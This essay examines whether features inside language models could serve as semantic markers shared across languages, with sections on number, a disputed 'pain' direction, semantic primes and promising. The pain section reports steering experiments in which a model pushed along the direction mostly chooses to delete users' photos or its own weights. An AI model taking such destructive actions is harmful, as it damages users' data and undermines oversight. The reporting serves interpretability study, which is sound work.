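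I think the circles represent numbers through their numerals, while the size component comes closer to representing quantity directly. This difference matters for whether networks share number concepts. Suppose two networks add perfectly, one in base 10 and the other in base 15. The first network's circles place 7 near 17, and the second's place 7 near 22. Churchland would have to count their concepts of seven as somewhat different, because the distances differ. On an inferential role theory, the two networks could have the same concept, since they reach the same sums. The circles would still make poor semantic markers for a language with another base or with few number words, but the size component might carry over.

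## Pain: a case with disputed evidence

A search for a pain feature has to start from a definition, because whether a sentence is about pain can't be checked the way a network's addition can. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue and colleagues use a wide definition that includes bodily pain, grief, humiliation and the frustration of repeated failure, but not fear, anger or sadness. It covers only pain that is happening now, to the one who has it.

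### Building the direction

The researchers wrote 200 short sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. The five pain categories are physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive. Moral pain means having to act against one's values, and cognitive pain means lasting confusion or repeated failure. Each sentence ends with "I feel:", as in "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and the researchers recorded the model's activation at the colon, where the next word should name a feeling. They also wrote a second version of the set from a rigid template, changing only a word or two between categories, but took most of their results from the natural sentences.

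The direction is a difference of means with the controls' main variation removed. Across the 25 open-weight models, its median AUC on held-out sentences was 0.98. The AUC was similar in models with 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, and in chat assistants and models trained only to predict text. This suggests that text prediction alone is enough for models to learn whatever the direction tracks.

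The pain feature might track injury instead of pain. To check, Tagliabue and colleagues scored "numb" sentences, in which an injured person explicitly feels nothing. They measured scores in standard deviations from the average of the 200 original sentences. Depending on the model, pain sentences averaged between +0.7 and +0.9, and numb sentences between −0.4 and +0.3. In every model, the numb sentences scored below the pain sentences but above the ordinary controls, so injury probably raises the score a little. The models tended to complete the numb sentences with "nothing", although "pain" was still about 50 times more probable than after a control sentence.

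The direction also depends on who is hurt. When the sentences were about "he", "she" or "they" instead of "I", the average score of the pain sentences fell from +0.84 to −0.07, and it fell in all 25 models. Third-person pain was still easy to tell apart from the controls, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

The researchers also checked which next tokens the direction makes more likely, as Liu and Deng did for latents. These included "hurt", "shame", "guilt", "worthless" and "pain", along with the Dutch *pijn*, the French *douleur* and the German *Schmerz*. The direction from the template sentences favoured more physical words, such as "burning" and "excruciating". The translations are the study's main evidence for a meaning shared across languages. They show that the direction can make the word for pain more likely in several languages, but they don't show that French or German sentences about pain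 activate it.

A search through sparse autoencoders was less successful. In three models with labelled latents, Tagliabue and colleagues kept the 110 latents that best distinguished pain from the controls, and none tracked pain reliably. Many responded to something broader, such as a user expressing an emotion. Of seven latents labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one became active, and only in one or two of the 15 comparisons. Yet all three models completed all 20 physical-pain sentences with "Pain", so they did contain the information. Absorption and splitting could explain why no single latent tracked it reliably.

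### Overlap with fear and other bad feelings

The first argument that the direction was specific to pain was that its average cosine was only 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative-emotion direction. But these values depend on what one subtracts from the pain sentences to get the pain direction. Suppose neutral sentences are at (0, 0), fear sentences at (3, 0) and pain sentences at (3, 2), where the first number measures unpleasantness. Subtracting neutral from pain gives (3, 2), which has a cosine of 0.83 with the fear direction, (3, 0), while subtracting fear from pain gives (0, 2), which has a cosine of 0 with it.

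The real controls include fear and negative emotion, so the method subtracts much of what pain shares with them. When Tagliabue and colleagues instead built every direction against neutral sentences, the pain direction's cosine similarity rose to 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. Their pain axis is therefore closer to what distinguishes pain from other bad things than to everything a model represents about pain. A direction for pain in the ordinary sense would presumably include its unpleasantness.

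### What word associations account for

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz applied the same method to the same sentences but used averaged static word vectors instead of activations. The table compares the results. The last row comes from a similar check that Tagliabue and colleagues added to the latest version of their paper.

| Test | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
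| Pain against controls, natural sentences (AUC) | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Pain against controls, template sentences (AUC) | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Pain against intense positive experiences (AUC) | 0.66 to 0.71 | separated in every model |
| Score of numb sentences | −0.67 to −0.07 | −0.4 to +0.3 |
| Cosine with sadness | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Cosine between natural and template directions | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.61 |

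The row for numb sentences most damages the original argument. An average of word vectors can't apply "no" to "pain", yet the static vectors scored these sentences about as low as the language models did, or lower, presumably because people use different words to describe painless injuries. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model has understood that nothing hurts. Barenholtz also found that the static vectors' cosines depend on what one subtracts, as the language models' do. A high AUC against matched controls, a low score for numb sentences and a small overlap with fear can all come largely from vocabulary.

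However, a static direction hardly distinguishes intense pain from intense positive experiences, which suggests that it responds partly to dramatic language. The language models separated the two in every case, although Tagliabue and colleagues give no AUCs for this test. Their models also had more similar directions for the two sets of sentences than the static embeddings did, and scored pain lower when it belonged to someone else. Two of the four static embeddings the team tested scored third-person pain clearly higher than first-person pain. An average of word meanings cannot explain these results, though richer word associations might. Barenholtz's analysis also does not address the steering experiments, since a static embedding has no behaviour to change.

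### Adding the direction to a running model

Tagliabue and colleagues added the direction while the models continued 50 neutral prompts, such as "I put the receipts in the drawer. I feel:". At low strength, all 25 models wrote of vague discomfort. As the strength increased, they wrote that they were worthless, unloved or a failure, and at the highest strength most produced repetition or nonsense. The texts contained almost no bodily language, even with the template direction. The words "pain" and "hurt" appeared in 9.9% of texts from the chat models and in 0.8% of texts from the other models.

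The researchers then tested how three Qwen 2.5 models chose between two buttons. A prompt described what each button did, and the model answered with the name of one. The released models mostly replied that, as AIs, they feel no pain, so the researchers first trained them to stop giving this reply. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first of two options when the researchers added different directions of the same length.

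| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

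Steering toward pain and steering toward sadness have similar effects when the alternative is to do nothing, but very different effects when the alternative is to turn on a lamp. The researchers also tested 100 more random directions on four of these comparisons, and at most five matched the pain direction on any one comparison. Steering did not change the model's accuracy on factual questions, so it had not simply broken the model.

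The reason for the model's choices is less clear. As Salvaggio (2026) notes in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, the first version of the paper argued that models harm users to relieve their own pain, but the researchers later removed that claim. When one button offered relief and the other did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. It also showed no clear preference for harm. When asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering apparently makes the model favor the harmful option regardless of the question.

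The effect is also fragile. At half the strength, most choices hardly changed, and at 1.5 times the strength, they depended on which button came first. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Emilio Ferrara repeated the lamp comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model and got similar results: 80% to 83% for pain and 16% to 29% for sadness. But in another version, where a relief button also deleted the photos, the released model chose that button in 92% of trials when the prompt described it first and in 16% when the prompt described it second.

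There is less evidence that the direction has these effects in ordinary use. Tagliabue and colleagues used 140 conversations in which users insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model. Such conversations raise the direction's activity, but in 560 choices without steering, the model never chose the button that deletes photos. Removing the direction left replies to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models. That result is also weak, because the models showed no distress to begin with.

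The recordings and the steering may not concern the same feature. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers built the direction from activations near the end of the network, after block 61 of 64, but added it after block 38 because adding it late had too little effect. Treating the two as one feature assumes that the direction keeps its role between layers. It may well do so, but the assumption matters here because the template direction favours "burning" at the output, while steering with it produces talk of worthlessness.

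### Asking a steered model what it feels

Ferrara tested whether a language model can report an injected pain direction, using Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Ferrara tested Qwen both with and without the extra training that removes its denials of feeling. The models carried out neutral tasks with the direction added. In a new turn, they chose a description of what had changed: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing.

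Steering changes what the model writes, so the model could answer correctly from its own text alone. To check for this, Ferrara asked the same question about the same text without adding the direction anywhere. Other controls used either no injection or random directions that disrupted the output equally.

In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the smaller models never named the injected pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. The larger Qwen model named it in none of 2,880 trials. Yet a linear probe on the activations just before the answer distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. Probes using only the altered text reached 58% to 77%.

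After training on 80 tasks in which the text was the same whatever Ferrara had injected, the models also learned to name pain correctly on every held-out task. But when Ferrara trained Qwen on six directions and then injected sadness, which was not among them, Qwen reported pain every time. The correct answers therefore don't show that training uncovered an ability the models already had.

One objection is that the models answered after the injection had ended. Ferrara therefore also kept the direction active during the question and the answer. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 38% of trials, but it also described a neutral passage by someone else as painful in 38%. The direction was affecting the model's writing generally, including its judgments of other texts.

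The lists of answers never included guilt or shame, which are closer to what steered models write about. This omission can't fully explain why the models didn't report pain, because in all 17,640 of its reports, the released version of the larger Qwen answered that nothing had changed. The models could report some injected concepts, since joy, calm and thoughts of the ocean made Qwen somewhat more likely to choose the matching answer, while pain did not.

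### Whose harm the direction tracks

Lake (2026) reports in *Researchers found a 'pain' signal inside AI models* that Cameron Berg, who co-wrote *The Pain Axis*, said the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain". The main evidence is a set of 420 short conversations. In some the user mistreats the model, in others the user describes their own suffering, and the rest are neutral. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the activation of the pain direction just before the model replied. It averaged +0.43 for mistreatment, −0.35 for neutral conversations and −0.60 for user suffering. Mistreatment scored above user suffering in all 25 models, whereas the fear and negative-emotion directions were more active for user suffering. The gap between mistreatment and user suffering was +1.03 for the language models, compared with between −0.44 and +0.30 for the four static embeddings.

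The two groups of conversations differ in the kind of harm as well as the victim. The model is insulted and rejected, while the user is grieving or has a broken arm. The researchers therefore rewrote some insults so that users insulted themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The average score fell from +0.58 to +0.12. Kind sentences addressed to the model averaged −0.03, so being addressed as "you" does not explain the high scores.

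Other tests suggest that "self" is the wrong word for what the direction tracks. When the assistant spoke the hostile lines and the researchers measured the activation where the user was about to reply, mistreatment scored +0.46, about the same as before. The result changed little whether the speaker under attack was the model, Marie Curie or a talking teapot. Presenting each exchange as part of a novel, so that the model was neither speaker nor target, reduced the gap to about a fifth of its size in a typical model. These results fit Salvaggio's suggestion that the direction marks the position of whoever is about to speak. Tagliabue and colleagues consider this possible but unproven, because they could not tell whether the models took on the characters.

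Ferrara found further evidence on both sides. In three models, first-person pain sentences scored about twice as far above their controls as third-person ones did, so the direction isn't just a marker for the topic of pain. Ferrara also tested 20 quoted insults and threats, presenting each as aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. At the late layer where the direction comes from, scores were higher when the target was the coworker or the user than when it was the assistant. When Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer, harm to the assistant scored clearly highest in 15 of 64 layers in the larger Qwen, 6 of 28 in the smaller one and 3 of 32 in Llama, mostly in early or middle layers.

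This is the better-controlled comparison because the wording is identical in all three settings, but it uses only one set of sentences and one framing for each target. Its result could be consistent with the self-insult result if the direction partly tracks one person attacking another, which happens when someone insults a coworker but not when a user calls themselves an idiot.

### Pain, talk of pain, self-reproach or harm to oneself

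If the direction means pain, it should be active for all five kinds of pain in the dataset, and the sentence results suggest that it is. Physical pain makes up a fifth of the pain sentences, so even if the other four-fifths outscored every control, the physical sentences would have to outscore controls in 90% of pairs to produce the overall AUC of 0.98. But the conversation results are evidence against this meaning. Conversations in which users described a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all 21 categories and below casual chat.

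That result is equally strong evidence against the idea that the direction represents talk of pain, because a user with a kidney stone is talking about pain. Static directions also put these conversations near the bottom, so the conversations' vocabulary may partly explain their low scores, but a good feature for talk of pain would still score them high. The researchers recorded only the last token before the reply, so the direction might still be active on the word "migraine" itself.

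Self-reproach best describes what steered models write. In Ferrara's own steering test on Llama, 9 of 10 completions at about the original strength contained words such as "guilty" or "stupid", while no completion at any strength contained a word for physical pain. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising, since the researchers' definition of pain includes humiliation and repeated failure. But self-reproach doesn't explain why a sentence about a knife wound scores high, or why the direction makes *Schmerz* more likely. It fits the steering results much better than the recordings, as one would expect if the direction had a different role in the layer where the researchers added it.

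Interpreting the pain direction as harm to oneself fits most of the conversations, if "oneself" means whoever speaks next. It also fits the original sentences about the knife, grief and humiliation. The main evidence against it is Ferrara's finding that harm to a coworker scores higher in late layers. Threats to shut the model down scored only +0.23 on the pain direction, compared with +0.70 on the fear direction, but this is weaker evidence because the threatened harm has not happened yet.

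Of the four, harm to the next speaker explains the most results, though partly because it is so broad. The disjunction problem takes an unusual form here because the researchers built the "or"s into the direction by averaging over five kinds of pain. Building a direction from four kinds and testing it on the fifth would help show whether models represent all five as one thing. If the test failed only for physical pain, "pain" would be a poor label for the direction.

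The models seem to have something in common. All 25 went through a similar sequence under steering and scored harm to the next speaker above the other speaker's suffering. The recipe doesn't guarantee this ranking, since three different categories of conversation ranked first across the four static embeddings. But Tagliabue and colleagues compared directions by cosine only within each model. Nobody has inserted one model's pain direction into another, as Zhou and colleagues did with activations for countries, so the evidence for a shared feature is weaker than for numbers.

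### The concept of pain and being in pain

As with jealousy, having the concept of pain doesn't require being in pain, and an animal can be in pain without having the concept. Only the concept matters for a semantic marker. The separation of sentences, the words the direction promotes and the response to other people's pain are evidence about the concept. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, study its role in decisions by tracing where Gemma-2-9B-it represents and uses information about pain and pleasure when it makes a simple choice.

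The welfare of AI systems depends on whether they are sentient, which *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) defines as having the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In the paper's tests, the prompt only states that a choice is painful, so a model could avoid that choice because it understands what "painful" implies, without feeling any pain.

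Tagliabue and colleagues looked for signs of a pain-like state, one that works as pain does in people and animals, whether or not the model feels it. They treat the link to the next speaker and the disruption of normal choices as evidence for such a state, and the absence of relief-seeking as evidence against it. They also mention that animals sometimes stop trying to escape from pain they can't control, so a lack of relief-seeking doesn't rule out pain. But then seeking relief and failing to seek it would both be compatible with pain, so the button experiment could hardly count against it. Steering might also lead the model to play a character in pain, or overload its decision-making.

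Ferrara's experiments bear only indirectly on whether these models have a pain-like state. The models fail to report a direction that changes their choices, so their denials of such a state would not be evidence against it. For the same reason, training a model to say that it is in pain would not show that it is.

Another direction has effects closer to those of a pain-like state. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered seven models towards good or bad states and then let them choose between options associated with those states. The models' choices shifted even when every visible word was the same and only their stored computations from earlier tokens differed. This effect was nearly absent in a model trained only to predict text and emerged during preference training, whereas the pain direction is already present in models trained only to predict text.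 OLMo 2 models used an unexplained reset tool on 21% to 35% of turns when steered with a direction for negative states, but on only 2% to 5% with the pain direction, though these figures come from separate runs. The direction that best matches descriptions of pain may therefore not be the one that models act to remove, and neither result shows that a model feels anything.

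## Promising, and which concepts human languages share

A feature could appear in every neural network and still be useless as a semantic marker if only some human languages can express the concept it tracks. Katz and Fodor wanted one list of markers for all languages, so the list can include only concepts that every language can express, which may rule out "pain".

### Semantic primes

Since 1972, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka has been compiling a short list of semantic primes, which are meanings that she thinks every language can express and nobody can paraphrase in simpler words without circularity. Goddard and Ye (2014), in *Exploring “happiness” and “pain” across languages and cultures*, list 65 primes, including "someone", "one", "two", "bad", "want", "feel", "do", "because" and "part". A language can express a prime with a word, part of a word or a fixed phrase, and that expression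 can have other meanings too. In many languages, for example, the word for "feel" also means "taste" or "smell".

"Pain" is not a prime, so Goddard and Ye define it in simpler terms. They say that to feel pain is to feel something bad, like what people can feel when something bad is happening to a part of their body, when they feel something bad in that part and can't help thinking "I don't want this". This definition uses bodily pain as the reference point but allows the English word to cover grief too.

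Words for pain in other languages don't cover the same range of feelings as the English word, according to comparisons by Goddard and Wierzbicka that van den Berg (2024) summarises in *Variation in the Association of Pain with Physical and Psychological Features*. In Yankunytjatjara, an Aboriginal language of Australia, *pika* means a bad feeling in a particular part of the body and doesn't extend to grief. The Warlpiri word *murrumurru* refers to a feeling in the body as a whole. French and Polish speakers use *douleur* and *ból* for psychological pain more than English speakers use "pain".

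In *Is pain a human universal?* (2012), Wierzbicka concludes that much writing about pain is ethnocentric. She objects to treating the English word as a neutral category, but she does not deny that people everywhere feel pain. She titled her reply to commentators *Pain: Universal but culturally shaped*, and in a later paper she discusses pain in connection with her tentative list of emotional universals.

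Tagliabue and colleagues' definition of pain includes grief and humiliation, so it fits *douleur* much better than *pika*. On Wierzbicka's theory, a broader feature would make a better marker. For example, Ognev and colleagues' latent for negative feeling in general comes close to a combination of the primes "feel" and "bad".

Critics dispute several of the primes. The Eclectic Light Company's *Words, meaning, and thought 3* (2015) objects that "feel" covers both emotions and bodily sensations, an ambiguity that other languages may not share with English. Defenders can reply that the rest of the sentence separates the two meanings, as in "feel something bad" and "feel something bad in a part of the body". But that reply depends on "part", and some linguists have claimed that Warlpiri has no word for it. *Talking about our Bodies and their Parts in Warlpiri* answers that "part" is one sense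 of *yangka*, whose main meaning is roughly "that one, you know the one".

This kind of defence makes the theory hard to refute, because an analyst who may use any sense of any word will usually find something suitable. The list of primes has also changed. It began with 13, and "don't want", which the analysis of pain relies on, was off the list for 15 years.

The most serious challenge to the list comes from the linguist Daniel Everett, who worked for years with the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon. He claims that their language has no words for the primes "one", "two" and "all". In *Understanding others requires shared concepts*, Wierzbicka replies that he goes far beyond the linguistic evidence. Experiments that Michael Frank, Everett and colleagues published in 2008 support Everett on "one". As the researchers took objects away from a group of ten, some speakers started using the supposed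 word for "one" when as many as six were left. Yet Pirahã speakers could match a set of objects exactly while they could see it, and made mistakes only when they had to rely on memory. People can therefore distinguish exact quantities without words for them, so a survey of vocabulary may miss concepts that people share.

### Meanings that share a word

A different method looks for what linguists call colexification, where one word covers two or more meanings, as Spanish *dedo* covers both "finger" and "toe". If many unrelated languages use one word for the same two meanings, people probably find them similar.

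In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, Youn and colleagues (2016) applied this method to dictionaries of languages from around the world. They linked two meanings more strongly the more often a single word covered both. In Lakhota, for example, one word means "sun", "moon" and "month". The resulting network was similar across groups of languages and largely independent of geography, environment and literary tradition. But van den Berg points out that the study covered only things in the sky and the landscape. Everyone sees the same sun, so the result is weak evidence about whether languages share concepts such as promising.

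Emotion words vary more. *The Meaning of Emotion*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes a 2019 study of 2,474 languages by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues. Austronesian languages closely associate "surprise" with "fear", while Tai-Kadai languages associate it with "hope" and "want". Language families that are geographically close had more similar patterns. Across families, the best predictors of which emotions share words were whether an emotion is pleasant and how strongly it arouses the body. This further supports using a marker like "feel something bad" rather than one for a particular emotion.

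For a bachelor's thesis, van den Berg looked up the other meanings of the word for pain in dictionaries of 84 languages from six families. Latin *dolor*, for example, also means "grief", "sorrow" and "resentment". In Indo-European languages, these other meanings were more often psychological and less often bodily than in the other families. Dictionaries leave out many senses, especially for little-studied languages, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it agrees with what Goddard and Wierzbicka found by comparing individual words.

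Surveys can also reach different results because they measure different things. *Semantics across the globe* (Fu, Chu and colleagues) used static word embeddings for 1,016 concepts in 53 languages and described each concept by its distances from a set of reference words. When the reference words stood for 13 broad dimensions, such as colour, taste, number and emotion, the average correlation between languages was about 0.56. When they were the concept's 100 nearest neighbours, it was about 0.32. Random groupings of words did worse than the 13 dimensions, so the advantage doesn't come only from averaging. A concept's broad character seems to be more similar across languages than exactly what it resembles, and the pattern is much the same between image and language models.

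### What makes something a promise

Promising is harder to study than pain or number, because the wording of a sentence doesn't settle whether it is a promise. Suppose Ben says, "I'll be there at six." This is a promise if Ana has asked him for a lift, a prediction if he is reading a train timetable aloud, and a threat if Ana has told him to stay away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the *content* of an utterance, which is the same in all three cases, from its *force*, which differs.

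The philosopher John Searle gave the standard analysis in 1969. When Ben promises Ana something, four kinds of condition apply:

- **Propositional content:** Ben says that he will do something in the future.
- **Preparatory:** Ana would prefer him to do it, Ben believes this, and it isn't obvious that he would do it anyway.
- **Sincerity:** Ben intends to do it.
- **Essential:** his utterance counts as taking on an obligation to do it.

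Some ordinary uses of the word fit badly. A teaching page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University gives the example "I promise John will be here on time", which is about someone else's action, unless the speaker means that they will make John come. People can also use the word without promising anything, as when someone says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in their sleep, or says "I promise you it rained" to insist that it did.

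Most promises don't contain the word "promise", as Kissine (2008) argues in *From predictions to promises*. "I'll proof-read your paper for tomorrow" normally commits the speaker, unless they add "I can't promise, though". Saying "I'll write those letters tomorrow" creates no commitment if the listener asks why they should care. A criminal who has just received a five-year sentence can't promise to spend five years in jail, since that doesn't depend on the criminal's will.

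A promise depends on a relationship between two people that a transcript may never describe. Recognising one requires knowing what both people want, what they believe about each other and what the speaker is free to do. By contrast, whether 37 is odd depends only on arithmetic, and whether someone is in pain depends mainly on that person.

Philosophers also disagree about where the obligation comes from, and so about what a promise feature would have to track. Searle derives it from a rule that makes certain utterances count as promises. Kissine thinks it arises from prediction. When Ben says what he will do, Ana makes plans that rely on it, and people who repeatedly mislead others lose other people's cooperation. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman 2022) holds that a promise expresses the speaker's resolve, and that resolving to do something already commits a person to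 doing it. A feature that tracked expressed resolve would capture the source of the obligation on Liberman's theory but not on Searle's.

### Whether every society has promises

In 1982, the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo argued that Searle had mistaken a Western practice for a universal one. She had lived with the Ilongot of the northern Philippines, who in her account had no act of promising like the one he described. Their typical speech act was a command, and they paid less attention to what a speaker privately meant than to the social setting in which others heard the words. She thought the philosophers' interest in promises reflected a culture that worries about whether people's words match their intentions.

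Searle's own theory contains a possible reply, because it separates the rule from the words that invoke it. English speakers say "I promise" and French speakers say *je promets* by convention, but Searle thought that both languages share the rule connecting a promise to an obligation. Rosaldo doubted both that the Ilongot had a word for promising and that they followed the rule, so this reply doesn't answer her.

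Kissine has a better reply. He cites evidence that obligations exist in all human societies, and his account requires only that speakers state intentions and listeners plan around them. If an Ilongot man says he will help with the harvest and his neighbour relies on it, the man has a reason to turn up whether or not his language has a verb for promising. Rosaldo could still say that this reason comes from duties the man already had to his neighbour. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which people with no prior duties to each other become bound by what they say.

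Kissine also appeals to child development, but that evidence is less clear. Studies he cites found that children under seven don't distinguish promises from other true statements, and that children grasp the commitment only at about nine or ten. He attributes the delay to the need to reason about what others believe about one's beliefs. But one would also expect a delay if promising were a social institution that children had to learn.

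Wierzbicka's method suggests a compromise, in which the components of "promise" are universal but "promise" itself is not. Roughly, a person who promises says "I know you want me to do this, I will do it, and if I don't, people can think something bad about me." A threat has nearly the same components, with "you don't want" in place of "you want". A network could therefore represent all the components without having a feature for promises. But a list of active components would not be enough to recognise a promise, because the network must also represent who wants the action and who will carry it out.

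### Two published promise latents

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, lists candidates for a promise feature in two models, with labels that language models wrote.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Active on, according to the label | Promises and commitments, often in formal contexts | Promises and commitments, especially broken agreements |
| Share of tokens on which it is active | 0.015% | 0.030% |
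| Words it makes more likely | "allegiance", "pledges", "pledge", "commitments", "loyalty" | "promises", "commitments", "honoring", "obligations", "integrity" |

The GPT-2 latent on Neuronpedia looks like a feature for the vocabulary of pledging. The word it promotes most is "allegiance", which Americans say after "I pledge". The Llama latent on Neuronpedia promotes words that are more about keeping promises, which is closer to the idea of obligation, but they would also suit news reports about treaties. The two latents share only one of their ten most promoted tokens, "commitments". The Llama list also includes a fragment that begins 64 Chinese characters. One of those characters starts the verb for fulfilling a promise, but the fragment is far too common to be evidence that the latent works in Chinese.

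Very little else is known about these two latents. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether either one activates on "I'll be there at six" when it is meant as a promise, or stays inactive on "I promise you it rained". There also appear to be no published tests in other languages, or of whether the latents affect a model's judgements about obligation. The labels don't distinguish making a promise from mentioning one, as in "The company broke its promise."

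### Decoding what a speaker wants

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides the nearest experimental evidence, though it concerns a simpler kind of intention. People who show a language model something they have made may want praise or criticism. Kwon wrote 120 messages, in pairs, that presented objects such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, and only an opening clause indicated what the sender wanted, for example by expressing pride or asking for bluntness.

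Kwon trained linear probes on activations just before the model's reply, using seven wordings of each intention, and tested them on an eighth wording. In a small Qwen model, accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, about the same as guessing. In five other models, the best probes also reached 100%. When the sender never stated a preference and the model had to infer it, for example from the birdhouse being a birthday present, accuracy was 87% to 95%, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

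Counting words is a weak control because it treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated, so it can hardly succeed on a new wording. Averaged static word vectors, which Barenholtz used, would capture their similarity, but Kwon doesn't report that comparison. Still, the rise in accuracy between layers suggests that the model computes something that isn't available from the words alone.

When people wanted praise, the small Qwen model gave it only 65% of the time by default and otherwise offered feedback. Steering raised this to 98%, and none of 48 random directions had as large an effect. But the same steering nearly stopped two Qwen models from criticising the work of people who had asked for criticism. Probes scored 71% to 86% at telling whether people wanted sympathy or a solution, but steering for these intentions did no better than random directions.

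These results make it plausible that models represent what a speaker is trying to do, which is part of recognising a promise. They don't concern obligations, and the desires they cover are about the model's own reply. But Kwon's design would work well for studying promises, because the same sentence can be a promise, a prediction or a threat.

### A test for a promise feature

Existing collections of labelled dialogue are too coarse for such a test. *DailyDialog*, for example, has a class of "commissive" utterances. The description of this class in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) includes "I'll make sure to take care of it this weekend", a promise without the word, but also "Sorry, I can't do that right now", which is a refusal. A better set would vary the wording and the act separately:

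| Situation | What Ben says to Ana | Uses "promise" | Makes a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana needs a lift | "I promise I'll be there at six." | yes | yes |
| Ana needs a lift | "I'll be there at six." | no | yes |
| Ana needs a lift | "I'll be there at six, but I can't promise." | yes | no |
| Ana doubts his story about the weather | "I promise you it rained." | yes | no |
| Ben is reading out his train's arrival time | "I'll be there at six." | no | no |
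| Ana has told him to stay away | "I'll be there at six." | no | no |

If researchers write equal numbers of all six kinds, a feature that only detects the word "promise" would get an AUC of 0.5, and one that detects "I'll" would get 0.625. The "promise" feature would score close to 1 if they instead compared explicit promises with ordinary text. Averaged static vectors would show how much the descriptions of the situations reveal about whether someone made a promise.

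The pattern of errors would be more informative than the overall score. A feature active on the explicit promise, the cancelled one and the rain would track a word. One active on promises and threats but not on the timetable would track declared intentions, or perhaps resolve. Kissine thinks that threats commit speakers as much as promises do, so the second feature might still represent commitment, but not one made to Ana that she could hold Ben to. Only a feature active on the first two rows and no others would be a good candidate for the concept of promising.

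The next step is to intervene on the feature. Three of the rows contain the same sentence, so researchers could copy the feature's strength from the story about the lift to the same words in the story about the timetable. They would then continue the story with Ben failing to arrive and ask the model whether he owed Ana an apology. If the feature represents promising and the model uses it, the answer should change from no to yes. Copying the strength in the other direction should change the answer for the lift story from yes to no.

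The experiment needs several controls. As with the pain direction, the exchange might push the model towards one answer whatever the question, so some questions should have the opposite answer, such as whether it was fine for Ben to stay at home without telling Ana. Researchers should also ask the model how likely Ben was to come. If only that answer changed, the feature would represent confidence in a prediction. If the exchange also changed the model's answer about whether Ben had to repay money he had borrowed, the feature would represent obligation in general. If no answers changed, the result would be inconclusive, because the model could work out the obligation again from the rest of the story.

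Testing whether the feature is universal would require native speakers of several unrelated languages to write their own versions, because translations from English could carry over English assumptions. The speakers would also have to judge whether Ben owes Ana anything. The misleading use of the word would need care, because French speakers can say *je te promets* to insist that something is true, but the nearest verb in another language may not allow this.

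If speakers of all the languages agreed and the feature matched their judgements, that would be good evidence of a concept shared across languages in one model. Disagreement between speakers would be more revealing, because it would show whose judgements the feature follows. If it followed the English speakers' judgements in every language, the model would be applying an English concept to everyone. If it followed each group's own judgements, it would be tracking local rules about what people owe each other, and the shared concept would be closer to obligation than to promising. These results would all concern a single model, so researchers would need to repeat the test on models each trained on one language. They still couldn't test Rosaldo's challenge this way, because there is far too little written Ilongot to train a language model.
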